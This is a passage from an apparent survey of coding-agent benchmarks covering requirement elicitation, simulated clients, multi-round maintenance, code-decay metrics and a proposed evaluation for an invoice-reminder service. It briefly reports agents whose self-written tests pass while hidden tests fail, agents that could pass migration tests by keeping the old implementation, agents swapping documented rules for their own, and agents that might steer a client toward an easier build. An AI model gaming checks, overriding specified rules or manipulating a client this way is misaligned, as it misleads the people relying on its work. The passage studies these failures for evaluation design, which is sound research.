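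- GLM-5.1's result rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when it received some example cases as files ready to run. It could have got the same examples by asking.

The jump to 61.8% is the most useful of these results because it separates the effect of feedback from the effect of information. The agent uncovered slightly fewer hidden details than before, but it could run the examples and see at once where its program was wrong. This supports the suspicion that visible tests are a main reason agents do so much better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. It also suggests that an agent should turn the owner's answers into tests as soon as it gets them. For example, if she says that builders have 30 days to pay, the agent could write a test that a builder's invoice gets no reminder on day 29.

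ICAE-Bench, like ProgramBench, asks the agent to reproduce existing software. The expected outputs come from running an existing program, and the simulated client wants that specific program. The agent questions the client instead of running the original.

### When to ask and when to work it out

Asking has a cost too, since the owner has a business to run. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the time it takes to put a wrong guess right, and q the time the question takes. It makes sense to ask when

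pL > q.

Suppose answering a question takes five minutes of the owner's time. If the agent has a 40% chance of choosing an email subject line she dislikes, and changing it takes two minutes, the expected loss is 0.8 minutes, so the agent should pick one without asking. But suppose it has to guess whether customers who were already months late should get the firmest email on the first day. A wrong guess could mean 240 minutes of apologetic phone calls. With the same 40% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 96 minutes, so the agent should ask.

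The rule applies only if the agent has noticed that there is something to decide. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in situations where they might not notice. The researchers took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from log files, and removed the goal, background information or constraints, or made them vague. Five models, each with four kinds of agent software, attempted all the versions, for a total of 20,160 runs.

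Without a clear goal, agents' completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some stopped to ask questions. When the constraints were unclear, such as which files were off limits, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of a reply by substituting the results of runs with full information. They estimated that replies would have allowed agents to finish much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the violations. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, but an agent that doesn't know about a prohibition can keep working. Some of the violations aren't evidence of poor judgement, because the agents weren't told the rule and nothing hinted at it.

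The agent's own tests won't reveal an omission either, because an agent that has never heard about a requirement, such as the 30 days for builders, won't write a test for it. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build AI agents for simulated businesses, such as one that checks supplier invoices. The simulated business user gave details only when asked, and Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements. The agents also wrote tests to improve their work, and 86 of 132 builds soon had near-perfect scores on them, although the results on hidden tests were much lower. In the Claude Opus 4.8 builds that the researchers followed step by step, scores on the agents' own tests rose by 16.9 points on average, while scores on the hidden tests rose by 3.2.

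Agents can also ask relevant questions that the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then studied which questions a simulated reporter could answer. For example, a user can give the web address in an error message, but not the internal state of the cache manager. Success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because useless replies distracted the agent. The researchers trained a small model to ask relevant and answerable questions. An agent using this model solved 36.8% of issues, the same as with GPT-5's questions, but asked 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1.

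For the reminder service, an agent might need to determine whether sending must be idempotent, meaning that repeating the operation has no further effect. The owner can't answer that question, but she can say whether she would rather a customer got two emails or none if the computer crashes halfway through the morning's batch. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how quickly agents get such details in short programming exercises. GPT5-Coder averaged about 1.5 exchanges per detail obtained and Qwen2.5-Coder about 2.4, though neither model is recent.

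Sometimes the agent shouldn't need to ask, because the answer is in the files. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so retrying would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking wouldn't reveal it, but an agent that reads the logs can still build the right thing.

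The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that the agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them. The eight strongest models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these partial instructions than with a full specification. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best with partial instructions, fell from 81.3% to 28.1%.

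After a failed delivery, the simulated user reports what went wrong, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four deliveries in all. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.7% and MiMo-v2.6-Pro to 62.5%, still well short of their results with the full specification. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts. In 21, the agent's own test run had shown the problem, but the agent changed nothing. In 25, it had replaced a documented rule with one of its own and kept it, and in 11 it fixed the reported case without fixing the rule behind it. An agent working for the electrical firm could make this last mistake if told that one builder got a reminder for an invoice he had paid. It might add his name to a list of exceptions, although the bank feed would show that he pays five invoices with one transfer, as other builders may do too.

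An assumption is therefore reasonable if the agent has evidence for it, or if a mistake would do little harm. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents to see how often such evidence exists. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from what it had already seen, and that the rest had to come from the user. The 52% may be too high, because the annotators knew how each session continued, which makes an inference look easier than it was.

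### How simulated clients differ from real ones

Language models are more cooperative than people when they play the client. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start, behaved more alike and complained less when things went wrong. Many also rated the agents more favourably than people did. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

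*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on real people in four countries, tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

SWE-Clar and ICAE-Bench avoid the most obvious problem by forbidding the client to volunteer details, but strict rules can make a client less helpful than a person. On the full ICAE-Bench, between 20% and 29% of the agents' questions got the standard refusal. Some of those questions were probably pointless, but others may have been sensible ones that the designers hadn't prepared for. A real client would have thought about those and made a decision. The results also depend on which model plays the client. When Peng and colleagues changed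 only that model, GLM-5.1's result on the 50 smaller projects ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%. The client that revealed the most hidden details produced the lowest score.

A simulated client may suit some agents better than others. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, yet none of the four suites for checking simulators detected it. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the client, the supervisor and the judge, and was also one of the nine models tested, three of them from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra, which came first, had helped to select the requirements and write the tests. Luna finished near the bottom, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself, and tests decided the pass rates. But Astra may have found it easier to guess requirements it had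 helped to select, and it beat Claude Opus 5 by only four tasks.

Simulated clients also have information that real clients don't. The client in SWE-Clar can give the exact names of data fields and the error code for each kind of bad input, and the client in ICAE-Bench has a description of the program's interface. The tests depend on this information because they only work with a particular way of starting the program and a particular output format. But the owner of an electrical firm doesn't know what an error code is. In Jackson and Zave's terms, she can describe her requirements and how her customers behave, and the developer has to derive the specification. In these benchmarks, the agent can get parts of the specification by asking the client.

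### Recovering requirements and forming them

All of these benchmarks fix the correct answer before the agent asks its first question. They therefore test whether an agent can recover requirements, mostly ones that were left out, but not how it would help someone decide what the requirements should be.

This happens even in SWE-Clar, which uses real material. Its client reports contradictions between requirements to the benchmark's maintainers as possible faults in the task, so the agent never has to deal with them. Where a real client changed a requirement during the job, the benchmark uses the final version. It also leaves out design work that would be hard to judge objectively, although design is where people are most likely to need to see something before they know what they want. In the original conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came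 up in the first quarter of the recorded period. Some of the later ones may have been reactions to what the freelancer had delivered, but message times can't show that.

The user in TiGanEval learns from seeing the product, but what she learns is fixed in advance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulates a user who changes her mind. It uses a question with a known answer as the end of the conversation and invents earlier wishes that lead up to it, so the original answer can be used to grade the agent's last action.

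Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, come closest to undiscovered needs. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. At first the user is aware only of the general ones and can't express the rest. If the model asks what kind of pet she wants, she doesn't know. If it mentions a cat or shows her a picture of one, she may recognise what she wanted, and from then on she can ask for it. Each newly recognised wish joins the ones she already had, so the set of wishes she can express only grows:

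I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T,

where I₀ is what she can express at the start and I_T what she can express at the end.

Clarifying questions can be useless when users don't yet know what they want. When Kim and colleagues told two small models to help users discover this, Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options instead, and its score on a writing task rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Models trained to offer options when the user was unsure did better still, and in a trial with 75 people, users were more satisfied and worked faster with them. The trial involved writing, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

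The tree is still a fixed answer, which a model derived from an existing story, article or drawing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can only discover wishes they were already inclined towards and never give one up. The owner of the electrical firm, by contrast, drops the firmest email after seeing it, and she may then think of something that wasn't in any tree, such as a list of people to phone on Monday mornings.

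The designers fix the answer because grading needs a stable target. Peng and colleagues explain that if they had written vague requests, the correct result would have been undefined, and a failure might have been the fault of the request. They therefore started with a precise program and removed information. If the simulated owner could decide halfway through that she preferred phone calls, two agents would end up with different tasks, and the designers would have to compare different products. An agent could also improve its score by persuading her to accept something easier to build.

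Keeping the target stable means that some useful behaviour gets no credit. If the hidden list requires the last email to be firm, an agent that shows the owner a draft gets the same score as one that writes the email without showing her. Showing the real owner a draft would have revealed that she would rather phone.

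## Change over many rounds of requests

When the owner of the electrical firm decides she would rather phone than send the firmest email, she will ask the agent to change a service that already works. More requests will follow, and the difficulty of each will depend partly on code the agent wrote before anyone had thought of that request.

Suppose her first paragraph doesn't say who at a customer's company should get the reminder. One agent stores a single address for each customer:

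```python
customer.email = "office@hillbuilders.example"
```

Another stores a list of contacts:

```python
customer.contacts = [Contact("office", "office@hillbuilders.example")]
```

On the day of delivery, both programs send the same emails, so no test that day can show which agent chose better. Three months later the owner wants a builder's accountant to get a copy, and after that she wants a different contact for each building site. The second agent adds entries to a list. The first has to change every part of the program that reads `customer.email`, or add a field called `email2`, which won't be enough if she asks for a third address. But if the owner never makes these requests, the list was unnecessary and makes the program slightly harder to read.

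A benchmark can find out by making the requests one at a time and having the agent continue from its own code.

### Long tasks and hidden sequences

A task can be long without testing how an agent handles change over many rounds of requests. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, on which an agent can work for up to 20 hours. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) give an agent up to five hours to build a web application from one written specification. In both cases, the agent receives the whole task at the start.

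Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the things the customer wants and y the program. In a long single task,

y = agent(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

In a hidden sequence, the agent starts with an empty folder, y₀, and each step uses only the newest request and the existing program:

yᵢ = agent(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁).

An agent that sees all the requests at the start knows that customers will need several contacts. When later requests are hidden, it has to guess, or keep the code easy to change in case it guesses wrong. NL2Repo-Pro describes a library feature by feature, but the agent gets all the descriptions at the start, so the work is still one long task.

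Agents have become fairly good at building an application in one go. The best model in Tran and colleagues' paper, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests in the browser. On 3 December 2026, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.52%. These scores don't measure how well either model's applications could be adapted to a second request.

A benchmark with hidden steps can still fail to test design. If the designers replace the agent's code with a reference solution after each step, the agent's poor early choices don't affect its later work. Prescribing function names or showing the agent the tests may also reveal how to organise the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both problems.

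### SlopCodeBench

The benchmark's name comes from "slop", programmers' slang for bulky, low-quality code. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the folder it left from the previous one, but no record of its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or their results. The specifications describe only what the program must do when someone runs a command or sends it a request over a network.

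One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. At the second, it must also search JavaScript and C++. The third requires it to match the structure of the code as well as its text, and the fourth requires it to correct what it finds. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules directly into the search code has to remove them at the second checkpoint, and may face similar work at the fifth.

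The strictest score counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for all the earlier ones. The isolated score ignores the earlier tests. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows directly, and leaves out those for unusual cases and error handling. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, has added newer models since the paper:

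| Share of the 196 checkpoints solved | Best in the paper | Best on the leaderboard, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tests so far | 14.8%, GPT-5.5 | 16.3%, GPT-6 Astra |
| New tests only | 28.1%, GPT-5.5 | 32.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Core tests only | 67.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

None of the 15 models in the paper solved every checkpoint of any problem. The rise from 14.8% to 16.3% is a difference of three checkpoints, from 29 to 32, which could easily be luck. More computation didn't clearly help either. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14.3% of checkpoints at medium effort, at $0.99 per checkpoint, and 12.8% at very high effort, at $4.17 per checkpoint.

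GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 55 checkpoints but all the tests at only 29. At the other 26, it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint, though these failures aren't necessarily regressions. If the search tool mishandled empty files from the start, it would fail the same test at every later checkpoint, even though nothing that used to work had broken. An owner would probably have complained about the empty files, but the agents in SlopCodeBench get no complaints, so they rarely have a reason to go back and fix earlier mistakes.

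Averaged over the models, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' own earlier code may have made later requests harder to complete, but the last request may also be harder than the first, whoever wrote the code. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the last request together with a well-organised program that passes all the earlier tests. If it did much better than an agent working on its own code, the agents' code would be the cause.

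*ViBench*, an earlier benchmark of web applications, offers some evidence that the code is the cause. Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2026) found that seven of the nine models they tested did worse when extending their own work.

### Measuring decay

Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself after every checkpoint. Their first measure, erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f gets a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines:

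mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f).

Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose the reminder service has one function of 64 lines with a CC of 12, and four functions of 16 lines with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 8 = 96 and each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12, so

erosion = 96 / (96 + 48) ≈ 0.67.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that rebuilds a list for no reason.

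Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and read the options with its own code, repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven options. In an earlier blog post, Orlanski wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers, and that both ended up with enormous functions.

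For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby programs to major frameworks:

| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The first two rows are more reliable than the rest because a step means something different in each column. For the agents, a step is one new specification, while for the GitHub projects it is the gap between two commits in a random sample of up to 30 from the project's history. That gap could contain one small correction or months of work. The sample also includes only projects that still exist, and badly organised ones may be less likely to last.

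Erosion is still a proxy for maintainability. It counts the entire mass of a function with a CC of 11 but none of the mass of one with a CC of 10, so an agent could reduce erosion to zero by splitting its long functions at arbitrary points.

One of the paper's experiments raises doubt about both measures. Three models received a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the GitHub average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But it solved only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, when it should have solved more if these measures captured what makes code hard to extend. The other two models' strict scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Perhaps three to eight checkpoints are too few for tidy code to make later changes easier, or perhaps the models focused on the prompt at the expense of the specification. This kind of tidiness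 may also matter less to an agent than to a person, since an agent can read a 240-line function in a moment.

### ViBench 2.0

Replit runs a platform on which people without programming skills build software by asking an agent for one feature after another. In November 2026 it published *ViBench 2.0*, which has 17 web products and 241 feature requests, about 14 per product. The products are complete applications, including server code. After the agent has worked through all the requests for a product, another agent opens the result in a browser and carries out test plans as a user would. There are 544 plans, an average of 32 per product, and a build passes only if all the plans for that product succeed.

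The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No model with downloadable weights delivered a fully working product. Progress has been fast, though. Over three releases of one model family, the share of builds that passed every plan rose from 3% to 53% on Replit's eight public products, and the cost of a build fell by more than half.

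To see how 98% of plans can turn into so few working products, suppose that each plan succeeds with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. A product with 32 plans then works completely with a probability of

0.98³² ≈ 0.52.

The same formula puts the rise from 3% to 53% in perspective. If these products also have about 32 plans each, the rate per plan went from

0.03^(1/32) ≈ 0.90 to 0.53^(1/32) ≈ 0.98.

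The earliest of the three models may therefore have got 90% of plans right, and the latest 98%. The strict score makes the improvement look larger than the rate per plan does, but it is probably the better guide for someone who wants to open a shop next week.

Strict scoring also requires a very accurate grader. If the browser agent wrongly failed 1% of plans, a perfect product would pass with a probability of 0.99³² ≈ 0.72. This is a real risk, because Tran and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 31.8% to 93.6% of individual steps. Replit reports that it validated its grading procedure to keep the strict score reliable.

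### Why failures cluster

Treating failures as independent is only a convenient assumption. A 2% failure rate on 544 plans means about 11 failures in one round of 17 builds. If all 11 occurred in the same product, 16 of the 17 products (94%) would work, but if each occurred in a different product, only six (35%) would. The rate per plan is the same in both cases, so a customer can't tell from it how likely she is to get a working product.

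Real failures probably fall between these extremes, with some clustering, because different features share code. If the login page of the reminder service is broken, every plan that starts by logging in will fail. If the program can store only one payment per invoice, the plans for part payments, refunds and outstanding balances may all fail. Early design choices are especially likely to cause groups of failures because later features depend on them. Some products are also harder than others, which has a similar effect on the totals.

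Replit's figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. The 65% success rate is higher than the 52% expected if failures were independent, as it would be if failures clustered. But the 98% is rounded, and a true value between 97.5% and 98.5% would put the expected rate between 44% and 62%. The products may also have different numbers of plans, which would raise the expected rate a little. If half had 16 plans and half had 48, it would be 55%. And the model that passed 98% of the plans may not be the one that completed 65% of the builds.

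### Known products and Replit's interest

Replit modelled the 17 products on widely used software, which makes the requests realistic but also easier to predict. When asked for a board with columns, a model trained on thousands of pages about a well-known task board can predict that someone will later want due dates, labels and comments, and prepare for them in advance. The electrical firm owner's rule about the client who pays at sixty days has no well-known equivalent for a model to learn from.

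Replit also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the kind of service that the benchmark evaluates. Georgian's *Vibe Check* explains how Georgian, an investment firm with a stake in Replit, helped build the first ViBench from anonymised versions of applications made by Replit's users. But Replit uses ViBench 2.0 to choose models for its own platform, so a flattering but inaccurate test would cost it money. It also holds out nine of the products, though outsiders can't check those results.

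On ViBench 2.0, one model family went from almost no working products to about half, while the best strict score on SlopCodeBench has hardly moved over several generations of models. This may be partly because the benchmarks test different things. A user clicking through a product seldom enters a malformed setting, but SlopCodeBench has many hidden tests of such cases, and agents have to work out the right response from the specification. The core score, which leaves these tests out, is much higher and has risen more. If some specifications don't make the right response clear, no model will pass those tests, however well it organises its code. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed every problem to confirm that it was solvable in principle, but such gaps in a specification are easy to miss.

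### Keeping old features working

ViBench 2.0 tests only the finished product. If the fifth request breaks the login page and the ninth repairs it, the build still passes, although real users would have been locked out in between. *PRODUCTWEBBENCH* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks for such breakage after every stage.

The benchmark has 320 tasks that change an existing website and 80 that build one up through 5 to 14 milestones. A simulated user reveals one stage at a time. Once the agent's website passes the checks for a stage, the software repeats those checks after every later stage. Unlike the agents in SlopCodeBench, these agents also receive a description of what failed. For each task, the designers wrote a correct solution and a plausible wrong one, such as a button that looks right but does nothing, and confirmed that only the correct one passed the checks.

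The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 3.5% of the tasks without leaving anything unfinished or breaking anything along the way. In 674 attempts at changing a website, the model did everything the user had asked, but in 190 of those (28.2%) the website still failed a check on the rest of its pages. A page might be blank, for example, or too wide for the screen.

In some of those 190 attempts, the website may already have had the problem. For 586 of the attempts that delivered the whole request, the researchers could compare the results with both the untouched website and the agent's own earlier stages. The agent had broken something that used to work in 18.3% of these 586 attempts, and in most of those cases the website still had a failing check at the end.

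The owner of the electrical firm could easily overlook this. If she asks for a new page listing disputed invoices, she will look at that page and see that it works, but she may not open the page for overdue invoices until Monday. A benchmark that tests only the newest feature would also miss problems in the older ones.

### Benchmarks from project histories

SlopCodeBench and ProductWebBench use sequences of requests written for the benchmarks, while SWE-CI, SWE-EVO and EvoClaw take theirs from the recorded histories of established open-source projects. Using these histories is attractive because people wanted the changes and made them in that order. EvoClaw carries the agent's code forward across 98 milestones, and Orlanski and colleagues cite a fall in pass rates from 80% to 38%.

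But the requests in a project's history depend on how its developers had designed it. Suppose the developers of a reminder program started with a single email address and spent their fourth month replacing it with a list of contacts. That request makes sense only for a program with their original mistake. An agent that had used a list from the beginning would have nothing to do, and one that had organised the program in some third way might not be able to follow the request. Benchmarks of this kind therefore start the agent on code that people wrote. Orlanski and colleagues object that the agent then never faces the full consequences of its own early decisions, although in EvoClaw it does have to build on its own later decisions. Public histories also bring back the problem of memory, because a model may have seen the next ten years of the project during training.

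*Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. Some chains start from an existing open-source project, and others start from nothing. Each step alone would be several hours of work, and after the first step the agent continues from its own code. The tests come from an existing source of correct behaviour. The strongest of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model.

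EvoCode-Bench also delivers its requirements in rounds, but Liu and colleagues point out that its user could have stated them all at the start. The same is true of most sequences of requests that designers write beforehand, because the later requests don't come from anyone's experience with the program.

### Reversals, old data, new dependencies and new maintainers

Maintenance involves more than adding features, because the owner may also change her mind about something she asked for, such as the firmest email. SlopCodeBench and ProductWebBench can't test this because they keep running the old tests. If the third request cancelled the first, an agent that obeyed it would fail the first request's tests. Replit's method could accommodate a reversal, since only the final product's behaviour counts.

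A small study for *FlowCheck* (2026) comes closest to testing the reversal of an earlier request. The researchers had three systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, build four applications and then change them in three further stages. One application was a task board with columns, which the agents later had to turn into a free-form whiteboard. The researchers recorded 23 different failures, with at least one in every application and for every system. Every system received the same scripted requests, so none of the changes came from a user reacting to what a system had built.

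Existing data also makes software harder to change. In one SlopCodeBench problem, mvvault, the agent builds an archive that has to handle three versions of its catalogue format and convert old entries automatically, which is a fair imitation of an upgrade. Another problem asks for a tool that changes the structure of databases. This is no closer to a real upgrade, because the agent is writing a tool for other people's data rather than changing a program that its own users' records depend on. The test data in both problems is also cleaner than three years of invoices typed in by a busy bookkeeper.

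Programs also depend on other software, which its makers may change or abandon. For example, the firm's bank might close the feed that the reminder service uses to detect payments. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) test a planned version of this problem with 20 tasks in which an agent moves an entire project from one set of technologies to another. They found that an agent can pass ordinary tests of behaviour by keeping the old implementation, so the grading first checks that the move happened. Each task is a single large change, so an agent never has to continue working on the result.

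In the last case, a new maintainer takes over the code. Every checkpoint in SlopCodeBench tests a mild form of this, because the agent has no memory of writing the code. *Take It From Here* (2026) adds the history of conversations with the user, and the agent has to work out which requests still apply. Six combinations of model and agent software attempted 37 such handovers and delivered a complete and correct change in 4.95% of cases on average.

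None of the six combinations ever produced a fully correct list of requirements, but supplying the correct list raised the success rate only to 8.11%, so the old conversations were apparently not the main obstacle. The agents usually kept the old features intact, with 91% of attempts passing the regression tests, but only 9% passed the tests for the new work. In contrast, the completed attempts on ProductWebBench did what the user asked and often broke something else. Much of this difference arises because the ProductWebBench group includes only attempts that had finished the request.

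*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company in which the requirements for each assignment are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

### A few months of requests

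If the owner of the electrical firm asked for one change a month, the average SlopCodeBench problem would cover less than half a year and the average ViBench 2.0 product a little over a year. The longest chain in Multi-step SWE would cover 15 months. The programs in ProgramBench have a median age of 7.9 years and a median of 646 commits, or roughly 80 a year. A feature request is usually larger than a commit, but even if each request equaled ten commits, the 14 requests for a ViBench 2.0 product would amount to less than two years of development at that rate.

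The results can't safely be extrapolated to longer periods. Erosion in SlopCodeBench rose by 0.026 per checkpoint from an average of 0.68, and it can't exceed 1, so it must level off within about 12 more checkpoints. Nobody knows how much effort changes will take after that. The agent might keep working at the same slow pace, or it might reach a point where every repair causes a new fault, as Carlini found near the end of his compiler project.

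Small failure rates also compound. If each request had a 95% chance of leaving everything in order and nobody repaired any damage, the program would have about a 49% chance of being intact after 14 requests (0.95¹⁴) and about a 5% chance after five years of monthly requests (0.95⁶⁰). In practice, people do repair damage, for example after the bookkeeper notices that the overdue page is blank and reports it. Request sequences without such reports exaggerate how quickly a program would deteriorate in use, at least when its faults are visible.

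The benchmarks also leave little time for circumstances to change. GPT-5.5 took an average of six minutes per SlopCodeBench checkpoint, or about half an hour for a typical problem. That is too short to expect a bank to close its feed, a bookkeeper to retire, or customers to learn to wait for the third email. Lehman thought changes like the last one would keep a program's developers busy for as long as anyone used it.

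## Designing an evaluation for new products

No published benchmark follows a new product from a vague request through repeated changes, a new maintainer, an attack and a breakdown, but researchers have tried most of the methods that such an evaluation would need. The evaluation of an invoice-reminder service proposed here combines those methods, but nobody has run it. It has an inexpensive entry test followed by six main stages.

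### The entry test

Reproduction tests are a good way to choose which agents to evaluate further, because a computer can grade the results without taking up clients' or engineers' time. In an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, presents the benchmark as a way to learn whether an AI system can do anything in software engineering if people tell it very precisely what to do. An agent that can't reproduce `cal`, even though it can run the original, will probably struggle to build a service that nobody has fully described.

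The pass mark should be low because an agent can fail a reproduction test on an obscure error message that the electrical firm would never see. The designers should also admit a few randomly chosen agents that failed, to check whether the entry test rejects agents that would have built a good service.

Reference tests become useful again once the service exists, because the designers can record its behaviour before each change and check that the next version preserves the behaviour that should stay the same.

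### The six stages

| Stage | What happens | Measures | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief | The agent gets the owner's paragraph and can question her and the bookkeeper | Decisions settled or missed, minutes of the clients' time | The clients, using the designers' list of decisions |
| 2. Delivery | The clients use the service for two weeks with a simulated bank feed | Required behaviour, contents of the delivered code, success at the clients' own tasks | Automated tests, an auditor, the clients |
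| 3. Changes | Eight requests arrive one at a time | New features, regressions, effort | Automated tests, the clients |
| 4. Handover | A fresh agent and an engineer, both new to the code, each make the same change | Completion, hours, regressions | Automated tests, time records |
| 5. Attack | Security testers get two days and a threat model | Forbidden outcomes that they bring about | The testers, with a colleague repeating each attack |
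| 6. Drills | An operator upgrades the service, overloads it and restores a backup | Lost records, missing or repeated emails, minutes to recover | Automated checks, the operator |

The clients in the first stage are a business owner and a bookkeeper who chase late payments in their own work. The designers pick a pair who disagree about something important, such as how soon the firmly worded email should go out, and leave the agent to discover the disagreement. They list the decisions any reminder service requires, such as what happens after a part payment, but don't write the answers. They have a separate copy of the agent answer questions about the requirements, as Li and colleagues did for SWE-Clar.

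Two agents may get different answers from their clients, so some of the tests need blanks for the designers to fill in with the client's decision. For example, the owner might decide that a customer who has paid half the bill should get only the polite email, while with another agent she might have decided on no email at all. The test checks for the answer she gave. An agent might talk her into whatever is easiest to build, so someone who hasn't met either client should read the conversations and mark any decision that the agent seems to have pushed.

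In the third stage, the agent doesn't know how many requests will come or what they are. The designers describe each request in terms of the firm's needs, so that it applies to any design. In the fifth request, the owner reverses an earlier decision, dropping the firmest email and asking for a list of people to phone on Monday mornings. The designers then have to remove the old tests for that email. In the SWE-Maintain benchmark, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*) likewise retired any test whose expected behaviour a later change had deliberately redefined.

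The clients will also make their own requests while they use the service. The agent should carry these out too, but they will differ between agents, so only the planned requests are suitable for comparing agents.

At the handover, the new maintainers get the code and its documentation but can't ask the first agent anything. The security testers then start with a link to one invoice, as a customer would, and on the second day they also get a former employee's password. They shouldn't know which agent built the service.

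For the drills, the operator upgrades a service that holds three years of untidy invoices, sends it ten times its usual load, and cuts the power while it is halfway through sending the morning's emails. The operator also restores last night's backup. This test is harder than it sounds because the restored service has no record of today's payments. Unless it rereads the bank feed before sending anything, it will send payment reminders to people who paid this morning.

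### Grading when several products are acceptable

Many benchmarks compare an agent's work with a single reference solution. Gorinova and colleagues argue in their position paper that this penalises other equally good solutions. They cite a study in which 29.6% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests behaved differently from the reference patch, and 7.8% failed tests written by the projects' developers. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, and comparing it with one reference can't show whether it is.

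They recommend checking for invariants, which are conditions every acceptable solution must meet, and using tests that allow more than one design. They all work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and could benefit from another of their recommendations, that benchmarks evaluate the software around the model as well as the model. Their objection to single references doesn't depend on that, and much of their evidence for it comes from other researchers.

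One invariant for the reminder service is that it never chases an invoice that the bank feed shows as paid. The designers can check this without prescribing any part of the program's structure. They supply the bank feed and a mail server that records every message, and run a property test, which checks a general rule on many generated cases:

```python
for history in random_histories(10_000):
    for email in run(service, history):
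        assert owed(history, email.invoice, email.time) > 0
```

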